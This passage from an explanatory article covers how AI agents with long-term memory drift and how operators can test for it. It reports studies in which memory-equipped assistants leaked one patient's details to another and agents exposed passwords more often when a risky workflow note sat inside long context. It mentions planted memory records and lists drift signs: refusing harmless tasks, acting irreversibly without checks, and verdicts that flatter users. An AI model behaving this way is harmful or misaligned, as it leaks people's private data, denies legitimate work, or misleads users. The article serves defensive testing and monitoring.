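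They applied this to eight memory designs in two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. In a typical violation, the assistant answered one diabetic patient's question with details from another's file. The violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that search widely and keep records for a long time. It stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that mostly used recent messages. These rates are high partly because the researchers selected requests that had caused a violation in a pilot run. A random sample of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Shuffling the order of the interactions mostly left the trend in place, so the trend depended more on what the store contained than on the order it arrived in.

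Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw. They gave each agent a note describing a workflow that could expose passwords, and surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer conversations. In all seven combinations of model and program, the agents exposed the passwords more often as the amount of surrounding text increased. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw (two of 20 test requests) and 30% on SecLaw (six of 20). The researchers suggest that routine talk about configurations made handling credentials seem normal. However, they had no control for length like the one Zhao and colleagues used, so the amount of text alone could explain the result equally well.

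The method carries over to an agent in service. The operator saves a copy of the store every week or month and keeps a set of test requests that covers several kinds of conduct:

| Test request | Right response | Sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly harmful task | Refuse | The agent carries it out |
| A harmless task that resembles a harmful one | Complete it | The agent refuses |
| An irreversible action with a problem that a check would reveal | Check first | The agent acts at once |
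| A sound piece of work and a flawed one | Judge each correctly | The verdict follows the user's known tastes |

The actions have to run against simulated tools, so that a failed test doesn't send a real payment. The tests also need a disposable copy of the store. In a design like that of *Generative Agents*, even retrieving a record changes the store by resetting the record's recency.

If the operator changes the model while the agent's memory is also changing, comparing last month's agent with today's can't separate the effects of the two changes. The operator can run the old and new models with both the old and new memory stores, then compare the four results to see whether the model, the store or the combination changed the agent's conduct. This test would have distinguished the effect of ChatGPT's sycophantic update from that of saved memories.

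The set of requests has to be fairly large. Suppose an agent fails 17 of 100 tests with the old store and 23 with the new one, because eight responses got worse and two got better. If the store had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. With 200 tests and the same proportions, 16 worse and four better, it would occur only about 1% of the time. Repeating each request several times also helps, since a model can answer it differently on different runs.

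When the tests reveal drift, the operator can remove suspect records from a copy of the memory and rerun the failed requests, much as DriftGuard's developers did to find planted records. Alternatively, the operator can check for risky retrievals before the agent responds. A monitor built by Al-Tawaha and colleagues caught 97% of violations in the medical practice and 98% at the registrar, but roughly half of its alarms were false, judging by the reported scores. The operator could send flagged cases to a person or have the agent answer them without memory, though the second option would deprive the agent of useful records when the alarm is false.
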